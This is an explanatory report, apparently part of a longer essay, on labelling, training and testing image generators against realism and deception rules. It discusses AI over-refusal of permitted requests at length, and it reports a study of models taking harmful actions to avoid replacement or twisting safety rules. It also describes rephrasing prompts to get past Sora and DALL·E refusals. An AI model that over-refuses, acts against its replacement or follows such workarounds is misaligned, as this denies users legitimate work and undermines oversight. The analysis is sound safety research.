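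The differences are modest on average but can change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels, comparing panels from one group with panels from all the others. Of 450 pairs chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 that the other panels would pass.

The DIVE raters also flagged many biased images that trained policy raters had marked safe. The policy raters were applying guidelines while the DIVE raters gave their own opinions, so some of the gap could come from the difference between prescriptive and descriptive labels rather than from oversight. Rastogi and colleagues didn't have the policy raters' demographic details, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

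It is unclear how much of this applies to realism. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* examined who could spot a single deepfake video and found that age was the only personal characteristic that mattered. Detection rose by 3.3 percentage points per decade of age, whereas Kim and Kim, and Xue and colleagues, found the opposite. Confidence, prior awareness of deepfakes and familiarity with the actor did not matter. A demographically balanced panel may therefore matter less for "Does this look real to you?" than for questions about harm. Experience can still matter for particular pictures, since a resident of Leeds might know that the flooded street doesn't exist. Raters' values also matter when the rule requires them to judge whether a likeness is degrading or a joke is fair comment.

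The remedy for this kind of disagreement is to store every rater's answer instead of one final label, because a model can't learn from disagreement that the developer has deleted. How a model can learn from divided labels is a separate problem.

### Five raters and one picture

Most developers do eventually need a single answer, and the method of combining raters can matter more than the raters themselves. Suppose 40% of people would take a picture for real, and a developer asks five people chosen at random whether it looks real to them. The chance that at least three say "real" is

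10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 32%

If one "real" answer from the five raters is enough to restrict the picture, the chance that it is restricted is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The picture, the public and the raters' eyesight are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the rule for combining the answers.

| Share of people fooled | Any one of five | At least two | Majority |
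|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 25% | 76% | 37% | 10% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

Small panels are also unreliable. If two separate panels of five judged the 40% picture by majority vote, they would disagree about 43% of the time.

More raters would fix that, but we would still have to decide whether a picture counts as real when a majority call it real or when at least one rater does. With 101 raters, a majority would call the picture real only about 2% of the time, while at least one rater almost certainly would. A larger panel makes each rule's results more consistent, but it also makes the two rules disagree more often. Choosing between them means deciding how many fooled viewers are too many, which is a policy choice even if an engineer makes it while writing a script to merge labels.

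A majority vote roughly suits the EU's average-person test for chatbots, but not its deep-fake definition, because it ignores viewers who are easily misled. Restricting a picture if it fools any one of five raters protects those viewers, but it would also restrict 41% of pictures that fool only one person in ten. That might be acceptable if the restriction is a small label, but it is hard to justify for a refusal. With a larger panel, a developer could instead restrict anything that fools at least a quarter of raters. A panel of 101 would correctly restrict a picture that fools 40% of people about 99.9% of the time.

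Statistical caution can also hide a policy choice. Mitrevska and colleagues counted a face as AI-looking only if the whole confidence interval around its average rating was above 60. Suppose a face averages 65 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 30. With 25 raters, the interval starts at about 53, so the face doesn't count as AI-looking. With 200 raters, it starts at about 61, so the same face does. This criterion is sensible for choosing experimental material, but in a rule about what people may publish, the result would depend on the developer's budget for raters.

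The wording of the question and the method of counting can also combine to make labels more cautious. If raters tend to overestimate how easily others are fooled, asking them about an ordinary viewer leads them to say "yes" more often, and acting on any single "yes" adds more caution. A developer who wants to protect easily misled viewers should adjust for them in only one place, preferably the threshold, where others can see and dispute the number.

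## Training a model to refuse at an unclear limit

Training a model to follow a rule takes more than labels. It takes several steps, and at each one a person or another model has to interpret the rule again.

### From the rule to behaviour

The developer first collects example prompts. OpenAI prefers a few informative ones for its specification. These are often hard prompts close to a limit, and each usually has a good and a bad answer. Choosing prompts requires the developer to interpret the rule. A team that takes "realistic" to mean photorealistic will collect requests for photographs and cartoons, so the training data may not include any requests for a fake receipt (E).

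Each prompt then needs a verdict from a person or a model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model may become overly cautious if human annotators don't get precise instructions. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as "make this person heavier" because it had no clear guidelines.

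In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Suppose the examples refuse a photorealistic picture of the mayor taking cash (A) but allow a cartoon of him (B). The model could learn to refuse photorealistic pictures, or to refuse convincing false accusations against real people. The examples fit both rules unless they also cover the photorealistic flood (C), which only the first rule would refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

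In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often another model, which interprets the unclear phrase separately for each answer. Random variation in its interpretation makes the reward noisy, while the trained model learns any consistent bias, regardless of what the human raters thought.

Developers also train separate classifiers to check prompts and outputs, sometimes with different labels and guidelines. A request must pass every check, so inconsistent interpretations of the limit increase refusals. If the chat model and two classifiers each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests near the limit, and their mistakes are independent, 27% of those requests fail (1 − 0.9³).

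### Hard and soft labels

Suppose 100 informed people look at the flood without a caption, and 40 decide that it breaks the rule. A hard label records only the majority's verdict, "allowed" (y = 0), while a soft label records the share who decided that it breaks the rule (y = 0.4).

A classifier estimates the probability p that a picture breaks the rule. Training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for estimates that don't match the label:

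loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With the hard label, the loss is −ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0. With the soft label, it is −[0.4 ln p + 0.6 ln(1 − p)], which is lowest when p is 0.4.

| Classifier's estimate (p) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The hard label rewards the classifier for being almost certain about a picture that divided the raters. The soft label penalises that certainty.

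A classifier learns from thousands of similar pictures. If 40% of the public would call each one a violation, majorities in panels of five will label about 32% of them violations. A classifier that can't tell the pictures apart will therefore learn an estimate near 0.32. With panels of 101 raters, it would learn about 0.02. Adding raters but keeping only the majority verdict makes a boundary case look more settled than it is.

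A soft label doesn't show why raters disagreed. If 40 raters imagined the flood on a news site and 60 imagined it in a game, adding the likely setting to the rating form would help more than keeping 0.4 as the label.

Divided labels cause a different problem in a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same kind of loss, so if 40% of the example answers to near-identical prompts are refusals, the model will tend to refuse about 40% of the time. Unlike a classifier with a fixed cut-off, the chat model can respond differently to the same request each time. Someone who asks five times has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of getting the flood picture at least once, if the attempts are independent. The refusals then mostly affect honest users who give up after one try. Developers can keep the divided votes for the classifier, but they should agree on one response before writing example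 answers for the chat model.

### The cost-minimising cut-off

Once a classifier has estimated p, the developer has to decide how high it must be before the system refuses. Let M be the harm from a missed violation and R the harm from a wrongful refusal. Allowing the request causes an average harm of p × M, and refusing it causes (1 − p) × R. Refusing is therefore better when

p > R / (R + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a missed violation, the cut-off rises to 0.75. For the flood, where p is 0.4, refusal makes sense only if a missed violation is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

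The same formula works for labels if R is the harm from an unnecessary label. If that harm is a twentieth of the harm from a missed violation, the system should label anything above about 0.05.

A classifier trained on majority verdicts from large panels would give the flood a 0.02 probability of violating the rule. The system would then allow it without a label, and would refuse it only if a missed violation were more than 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A developer who discards the minority votes has therefore largely made the decision before anyone considers the harms.

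The harm, M, also differs between cases. A false picture of a mayor taking a bribe can end a career, while a forged receipt might cost an employer €60. A single cut-off for "realism" is unlikely to suit both.

Some developers put unequal penalties into training instead by multiplying the loss on violations by a weight. A weight of 3 raises the estimate for the flood from 0.4 to 0.67, and a cut-off of 0.5 then gives the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.25 on an unweighted classifier. If one team applies the weight and another also lowers the cut-off to 0.25, the system behaves as if the penalty were nine to one and refuses any picture that more than 10% of raters would object to.

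In the formula, p stands for the probability of a violation. But if people disagree because they interpret the rule differently, p is only the share who hold one interpretation. Weighing the minority's view this way can still be sensible, but the developer could also rewrite the rule.

### Training on the text of the rule

Labels leave out most of the reasoning behind a rule, so developers have looked for ways to train models on the rule's text. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke the wanted behaviour into small rules, for example that a refusal shouldn't be judgmental, and had a language model grade answers against them. Their models scored 97.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while a baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7. The method needs only a small amount of human data. For a realism test, however, somebody would still have to decide whether the small rules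 should cover photorealism, plausibility or something else.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason about the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the procedure. A reasoning model receives a prompt along with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it. A judge model removes unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original prompts without the policy text, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it without seeing it. After this, the model is trained with reinforcement learning.

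The model still had to choose between complying and refusing, largely by guessing the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

Their alternative, safe completions, judges the answer instead of the request. The model can answer fully, give only the permissible part, or decline with a reason and a constructive alternative. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

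r = h × s

A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative.

With invented scores, flatly refusing to depict the flood might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, depicting it with a "breaking news" banner might earn 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and depicting it without the banner might earn 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The model learns to leave out the banner because that earns the highest score.

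Now suppose the grader is inconsistent about whether the rule covers an invented street, and scores the flood picture without a banner 1 for safety half the time and 0 otherwise. That picture's average reward falls to 0.45. A watercolour of the flood that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety now earns more, so the model learns to give every user a watercolour. Under safe completions, an unclear rule can therefore lead to needlessly weak substitutes instead of refusals. These substitutes are harder to count than refusals because the user still gets a picture.

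The evidence for safe completions is good, but it concerns text. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain arises because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

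Human reviewers saw 2,000 prompts, each with one answer from the safe-completion model and one from the refusal-trained model, and did not see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. OpenAI still uses the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safe completions for under-18s and for agents.

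### Newer methods

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before fine-tuning in which the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification. In one experiment, two copies of a model received different explanations for the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on American culture. Both copies then trained on identical examples. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions. An explanation can therefore influence which of several possible rules a model learns from ambiguous examples.

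Li and colleagues also tested whether models would take harmful actions at work to avoid being replaced. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A baseline modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Explaining the reasons for rules also helped models apply them. In the first model, the rate of reasoning that twisted a safety rule to justify harm fell from 20% to 2% when the specification included explanations, and to 12% when it included more detailed subrules instead. For E, this suggests telling the model that a rule on receipts exists to prevent fraud, so that it has a reason to treat a stage prop differently.

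But a few contrary examples can undo this. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught a model a charter for choosing crews for trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

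A set of boundary cases for a realism test could easily contain 2% of questionable verdicts. If most of these are refusals of harmless flood scenes, the model might learn to avoid photorealism in general while still explaining the intended rule correctly. This is an extrapolation from a fictional shipping game in which all the contrary examples favoured the same side. Mixed contradictions also seem to do damage, since the learned motivation weakened when 10% of the examples favoured each side.

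Baines and colleagues also found that the model learned rules poorly if fine-tuning never demonstrated them. Compliance with two such clauses was 19% without midtraining on the charter and only 53% with it, even though the midtraining documents included examples of models following them. Midtraining helped less when the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions. A developer who wants a model to handle receipts should include receipts in the training examples.

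Other recent work changes the reward or the size of the model. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards the reasoning and the final answer separately, so that a model can explore a worrying interpretation of a prompt without refusing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes enlarging a teacher model, which the developer Reflection uses for safety training, from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%. A larger model is apparently better at recognising permissible requests, but someone still has to define the limit.

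### The two modes of Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a rare test of safe completions on images. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, first in instant mode and then several times in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can use tools before it draws. Before OpenAI's filters removed any images, 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) broke the policy in instant mode, compared with 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) in thinking mode.

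OpenAI attributes the difference to safe-completion training, which taught the thinking model to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture. That is plausible, but the modes also differ in reasoning and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
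| Forbidden images left, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

After filtering, the two modes are almost equally safe. The check on the prompt alone caught 77.2% of the forbidden images in instant mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode, probably because the thinking model had already dealt with the obvious requests and left the filters with harder cases. So safe completions may help users, who get a harmless picture instead of a block, more than they improve the safety of the whole system. The card doesn't measure how useful those pictures were, or how many of them the filters would have blocked by mistake.

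The verdicts also came from a model, with OpenAI using the consensus of ten judgements by one grader. This reduces random variation but does not correct consistent errors in applying the policy. If the grader and the filters misapply the policy in the same way, the figures will look better than they should.

### Does disagreement between models reveal unclear rules?

If unclear rules lead models to behave differently, developers might find those rules by looking for disagreement between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale from 0 to 6 for how strongly an answer could favour each value. The researchers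 used this scale to score the answers automatically, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. By majority vote of the judges, all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Zhang and colleagues take a failure by all five as a sign of a problem in the specification, and some of their examples support this. Under the specification, for instance, models should assume good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, so either answering or refusing a doubtful research question could violate it.

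The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. If one judge's objection were enough to count as a failure, the failure rate would rise from 9.7% to 49.4%. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang, and it declined. One judge thought the refusal respected the user's real interests, while another thought it violated the exception for transforming material the user supplies.

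Disagreement between models therefore helps in choosing which cases people should review, but it is weak evidence that a rule is unclear. Models from different companies follow different rules, and a less capable model may misapply a clear one. Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is clear either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the specification required them to write it. Models trained on similar labels could all refuse harmless requests to depict floods, and people looking only for disagreement would miss the error.

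He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, study the rules more directly. They took 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. They measure disagreement by entropy:

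H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. The entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Courts limit disagreement by following shared methods of interpretation, such as reading a law narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. When He and colleagues told all five models to use the same method, disagreement usually fell. Without such instructions, all five tended towards broad readings, though this varied by rule. A grader with that tendency would probably apply a ban on realistic images to too many pictures.

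Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and the new version said that they must not "promote or condone" it. When one model applied twelve methods of interpretation to each version, average entropy fell from 0.265 for the original to 0.027 for the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe doesn't discourage torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, though it clearly obeys the new one. Much of the disagreement between interpretations may have been about whether the rule applied to unrelated conversations.

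He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention. For example, replacing "could be mistaken for real" with "looks as if a camera took it" would probably make judges agree much more often, but the new rule would block the flying sphinx and allow a typed forgery. Developers should use disagreement to find clauses that need work, then check each new version against cases they have already agreed how to decide.

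### Alternatives to refusal

Even with a better rule, some requests will remain doubtful, and a model can often offer something between refusal and full compliance. How often this works depends on the subject. In OpenAI's later tests of Images 2.5, the larger model produced a harmless picture for 90.4% of hostile political prompts but only 10.4% of sexual ones.

The table lists what four alternatives would cost honest users.

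| Alternative | Mayor taking cash (A) | Flood (C) | Receipt (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the style | A satirist can use a cartoon; a film-maker can't | Useless for a realistic game or an emergency drill | Useless as a prop in a close-up |
| Drop the identity | The satirist loses the target | A climate campaigner loses the named town | A film-maker loses the real café that agreed to appear |
| Add a visible mark | Spoils a film shot | Fine for a briefing; spoils a game | Fine for a lesson; may confuse the accounting software under test |
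| Ask about purpose | An extra message, and perhaps an unwelcome question about politics | An extra message | An extra message |

For A, replacing the real mayor with an invented one prevents most of the harm, because the picture then makes no real person look corrupt. That works for a training course on corruption, but for satire a cartoon of the real mayor is better. A visible mark showing that the image is fake gives weaker protection, since people can crop it out and even a known fake can hurt the mayor's reputation.

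C is harder because there is no person to remove, and a watercolour usually wouldn't serve the purpose of the request. A visible mark is reasonable if the prompt names a real town, but the model should usually make the picture as requested if the street is invented and there is no news banner.

For E, the best default is an invented restaurant, which works for most plays, lessons and software tests. A mark such as "specimen" prevents more fraud, and a theatre audience is unlikely to read it from the tenth row.

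Asking about purpose can help the model choose which version to produce, though it won't catch a careful liar. Someone who says a receipt is for a play can get one from an invented restaurant, which suits an honest user and is of limited use to a fraudster. If the request is already clear enough for the model to choose, it should not ask.

The model should also tell the user what it changed. A teacher who asks for a picture of a flood in Leeds and gets one of an unnamed town may not notice until the lesson. The more conservative approach in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing limit on what a model refuses but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. For a wrongly refused request, that is better than a bare "no", but the user still doesn't get the picture the rule should have allowed.

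## Testing whether a model keeps to the limit

To check whether training worked, a developer gives the finished system a set of requests and looks at how it responds. Some requests must break the rule, to test whether the system stops them. Others must be permitted but close to the limit, like the cartoon of the mayor taking cash (B), because a system that refused everything would pass a test of violations alone. The test also needs boundary cases, such as the insurance advertisement with a generated flood, to show what the system does where the rule is unclear.

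Boundary cases should be scored separately from clear ones. Suppose a test has 400 clearly violating prompts, 400 clearly permitted ones and 200 boundary cases, and two systems each handle 95% of the clear prompts correctly. One refuses every boundary case and the other allows them all. If a narrow majority of raters calls each boundary case a violation, the strict system scores 96% overall and the lenient one 76%. If a narrow majority of a different panel calls each one permitted, the scores swap.

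### Two metrics for the GPT-4o generator

Even without boundary cases, a single score can hide a trade-off between avoiding forbidden output and avoiding over-refusal. In its March 2025 tests of the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI scored these separately, as "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", with and without the chat model's own refusals.

| Test prompts | Chat-model refusals | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
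|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | Off | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human red teaming | On | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | Off | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated red teaming | On | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic use | Off | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic use | On | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human red-teaming prompts, the refusals cut forbidden outputs from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

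Whether adding the refusals improves a single combined score depends on the mix of prompts. The figures here assume that the first metric is a share of violating prompts and the second a share of permitted ones, as OpenAI later defined them for Sora 2. If violating prompts make up half the test, adding the refusals lowers the combined score from about 95% to 91%. If they make up 90%, it raises the score from about 95% to 96%. The two designs score the same when about 84% of the prompts are violating, so a developer could make either one look better by choosing the test prompts.

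In OpenAI's breakdown for erotic content, the refusals lowered not_overrefuse by only 2.8 points on human red-teaming prompts, compared with 8.5 points overall. The chat model must therefore have been more overcautious on some other subjects.

It's a little surprising that not_unsafe was lower on realistic prompts than on prompts from people attacking the system. The two sets probably contain different mixes of subjects, which is another reason to be wary of comparing their totals.

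### How many blocks are correct

The 0.3-point changes on the realistic prompts look like an even trade, but they aren't if violating requests are rare.

Take a system that catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted requests, and assume that 1% of requests are violations. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 permitted requests. Only 95 of its 590 blocks, or about 16%, are correct. In general,

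precision = v × c / [v × c + (1 − v) × b]

where v is the share of requests that violate the rule, c is the share of those that the system catches, and b is the share of permitted requests that it blocks. In this example, catching every violation would raise precision only to about 17%, while halving b would raise it to about 28%.

With the same 1% assumption, OpenAI's realistic figures imply that the chat model's refusals stop 0.3 more violations per 10,000 requests and block about 30 more permitted requests, or roughly 99 wrongful refusals for each extra violation stopped. Even if 10% of requests were violations, the ratio would be nine to one. A developer could reasonably accept either ratio to prevent sexualised images of children, but not to prevent pictures of floods.

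### Later system cards

For Sora 2, OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, graded the resulting videos, and checked which ones its filters blocked. Across the six policy areas it reported, the filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos and let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of benign ones.

None of the six rows covers deceptive content. The closest ones cover forbidden political persuasion and sexual content that uses a person's likeness, and a realistic flood in an invented street (C) would fit neither. This may be because OpenAI thinks some deceptive content is too contextual for classifiers to detect easily, and graders would lack the caption too. OpenAI could still have included a row for deceptive content and reported how often graders disagreed.

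OpenAI's Images 2.0 card of April 2026 lists more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events as a new risk. But it gives only pooled results for each mode, with no breakdown by subject of the forbidden pictures that got past the filters, and it gives no over-refusal rate.

OpenAI also does not define the "consensus" of ten grader judgements that made a picture a violation. The definition matters mostly for borderline pictures. If the grader has a 60% chance of calling a particular picture a violation each time, a rule requiring at least six of the ten judgements would count it as a violation about 63% of the time, while a rule requiring all ten would do so only 0.6% of the time.

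OpenAI published the Images 2.5 card on 8 September 2026. The card improves on the previous one by dividing the results by policy area, but it reports results only for hostile prompts, so a system that refused every request would produce no forbidden pictures. It again gives no over-refusal rate, although OpenAI had published one for both the GPT-4o generator and Sora 2.

Some rows also cover few prompts. In the political row, OpenAI reports that forbidden pictures reached the user for 0.35% of prompts with the larger 2.5 model, 0.71% with the smaller one and 1.06% with Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and three pictures out of about 280 prompts. With a single failure in a test that size, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often forbidden pictures reached users is statistically significant.

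The "Other" row covers fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, along with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and image-based requests. The larger model showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of the prompts in that row. We can't tell from that combined figure how the model handles the photorealistic mayor taking cash (A), and the flood doesn't clearly fit any row.

Other companies have published less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) scores picture quality on 13 tasks but gives no figures for safety or over-refusal, and its list of six kinds of harmful content doesn't include deception. It refers readers to the underlying model's card for more on safety. The May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes human and automated red teaming of a video model but doesn't give the results. Google did restrict that model's ability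 to change what people say in a video, a sensible precaution that doesn't require scoring how realistic the video is.

Google does consider over-refusal for its chat models, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports "low unjustified refusals". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists newer cards for the image generator Nano Banana 2.1 (October 2026) and the video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (November 2026), so Google's practice for generators may have changed.

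Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) tells users not to generate content intended to deceive. It summarizes the safety results in one sentence, describing them as "broadly consistent with the prior model version".

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Outside researchers have filled part of the gap. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 harmless image prompts that sound dangerous, in nine categories such as privacy, violence and illegal activities, and 1,785 harmful counterparts to some of them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the prompts, mostly by adapting questions meant for chatbots, and labelled them as harmless or harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and, in every category, agreed with more than 92% of the model's "harmless" labels.

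The researchers kept prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the refusal rates apply to prompts likely to provoke refusals, not to everyday use. The last column below gives a signal detection measure calculated from the average rates, counting a refusal as the answer "harmful".

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 0.7 |
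| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 0.5 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 0.5 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.2 |

Cheng and colleagues found that safer systems also over-refused more, with a rank correlation of 0.898, and they call this a fundamental trade-off. The d′ values suggest that the trade-off is only partly fundamental. DALL·E 3 refused far more prompts in ChatGPT than through the API (the interface for software developers), but the ChatGPT version was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Much of the correlation may come from how strict each company chose to be. All five systems are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

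In the illegal activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1-Pro refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. For example, they refused a harmless prompt for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted a prompt for people planning such routes in a warehouse. The fictional setting should have made the first request safer, but it apparently had little effect on what the systems refused.

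OVERT doesn't test realism separately, because none of its nine categories concerns content that people could mistake for real. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately left out prompts that have both a harmless and a harmful reading, such as a baby asleep in a puddle of red paint, which would look like blood. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the boundary cases, probably including the flood and the restaurant receipt (E), which are harmless or harmful depending on what the user does with them.

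Researchers could use this method to build a realism benchmark by changing the policy in the instructions to the model that writes the prompts, but they would first have to define "realistic" for that model.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut DALL·E 3's refusals in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. A test that counted only refusals would have made the rewriting look almost completely successful.

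*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether models follow its specification. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, each with a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that situation. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

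The March 2026 version covers only text, so it doesn't test realistic images. It also concentrates on simple, everyday requests and averages fewer than three prompts per clause. But its way of checking the correct answers is worth copying. The team wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them compliant or non-compliant, and checked that each rubric led to the same verdicts. For a realism test, the equivalent would be a few finished pictures on each side of the limit, with reasons given for each.

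### NewsGuard's test of Sora

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested the kind of content that the Sora 2 card left out. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report that two analysts asked for videos of 20 false claims that had spread in the previous weeks. The analysts skipped claims about named public officials because OpenAI already had a policy of blocking public figures. Sora produced videos for 11 claims on the first attempt. The analysts rephrased the nine refused prompts up to twice, for example by changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official", and got videos for five more.

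That makes 16 out of 20, or 80%, although with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading out the falsehood, so a narrow rule against fake broadcasts would have caught most of them without anyone scoring their realism.

The correct answers in this test come from fact-checking, which shows that the claims were false but not that Sora should have refused to make the videos. A typical prompt briefly described an event, such as saboteurs derailing a train carrying Western aid in Ukraine. Sora would have needed to check recent news to know that this hadn't happened, and a film-maker could legitimately want the same scene. NewsGuard tested no permitted prompts, so a version of Sora that refused every video about current events would have scored perfectly.

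The check is still useful because it shows that ordinary wording was often enough to get a convincing false report. It also shows how quickly such results can change. The phrase "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced videos resembling President Zelensky on 10 October 2025, but Rubinson and Chomnalez couldn't repeat this five or six days later.

### When the grader is a model

Automated tests usually use another model to judge thousands of pictures. In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise generated documents and screenshots. They used GPT Image 2 to make 600 images, such as official notices, receipts, chat windows and news pages, that contained invented claims. They also collected 450 real images of similar kinds. They labelled each image as generated or real according to how it was made, regardless of whether its claims were true.

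On average, 15 models recognised only 31.2% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 17.1% of the real ones. Performance varied enormously.

| Judge | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| Individual students | 60.2% | 35.8% | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 missed nearly nine in ten fakes, but it separated real from generated images slightly better than the students did. It mostly had a very strong tendency to answer "real". (The students judged a sample of 200 images, so the comparison is approximate.)

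When models wrongly accepted a fake, 66.1% of their explanations cited its structured layout and 61.1% cited the conventions of a screenshot or app. These explanations suggest that models treat an official appearance as evidence of an official source, though they may not reveal the actual cause of a mistake. *AI's blind spot* (Tuoi Tre News, 2025) reports that a chatbot failed to recognise a fake picture that it had generated itself. People in the Philippines had asked it about the picture, which had gone viral and showed a lawmaker involved in a corruption scandal.

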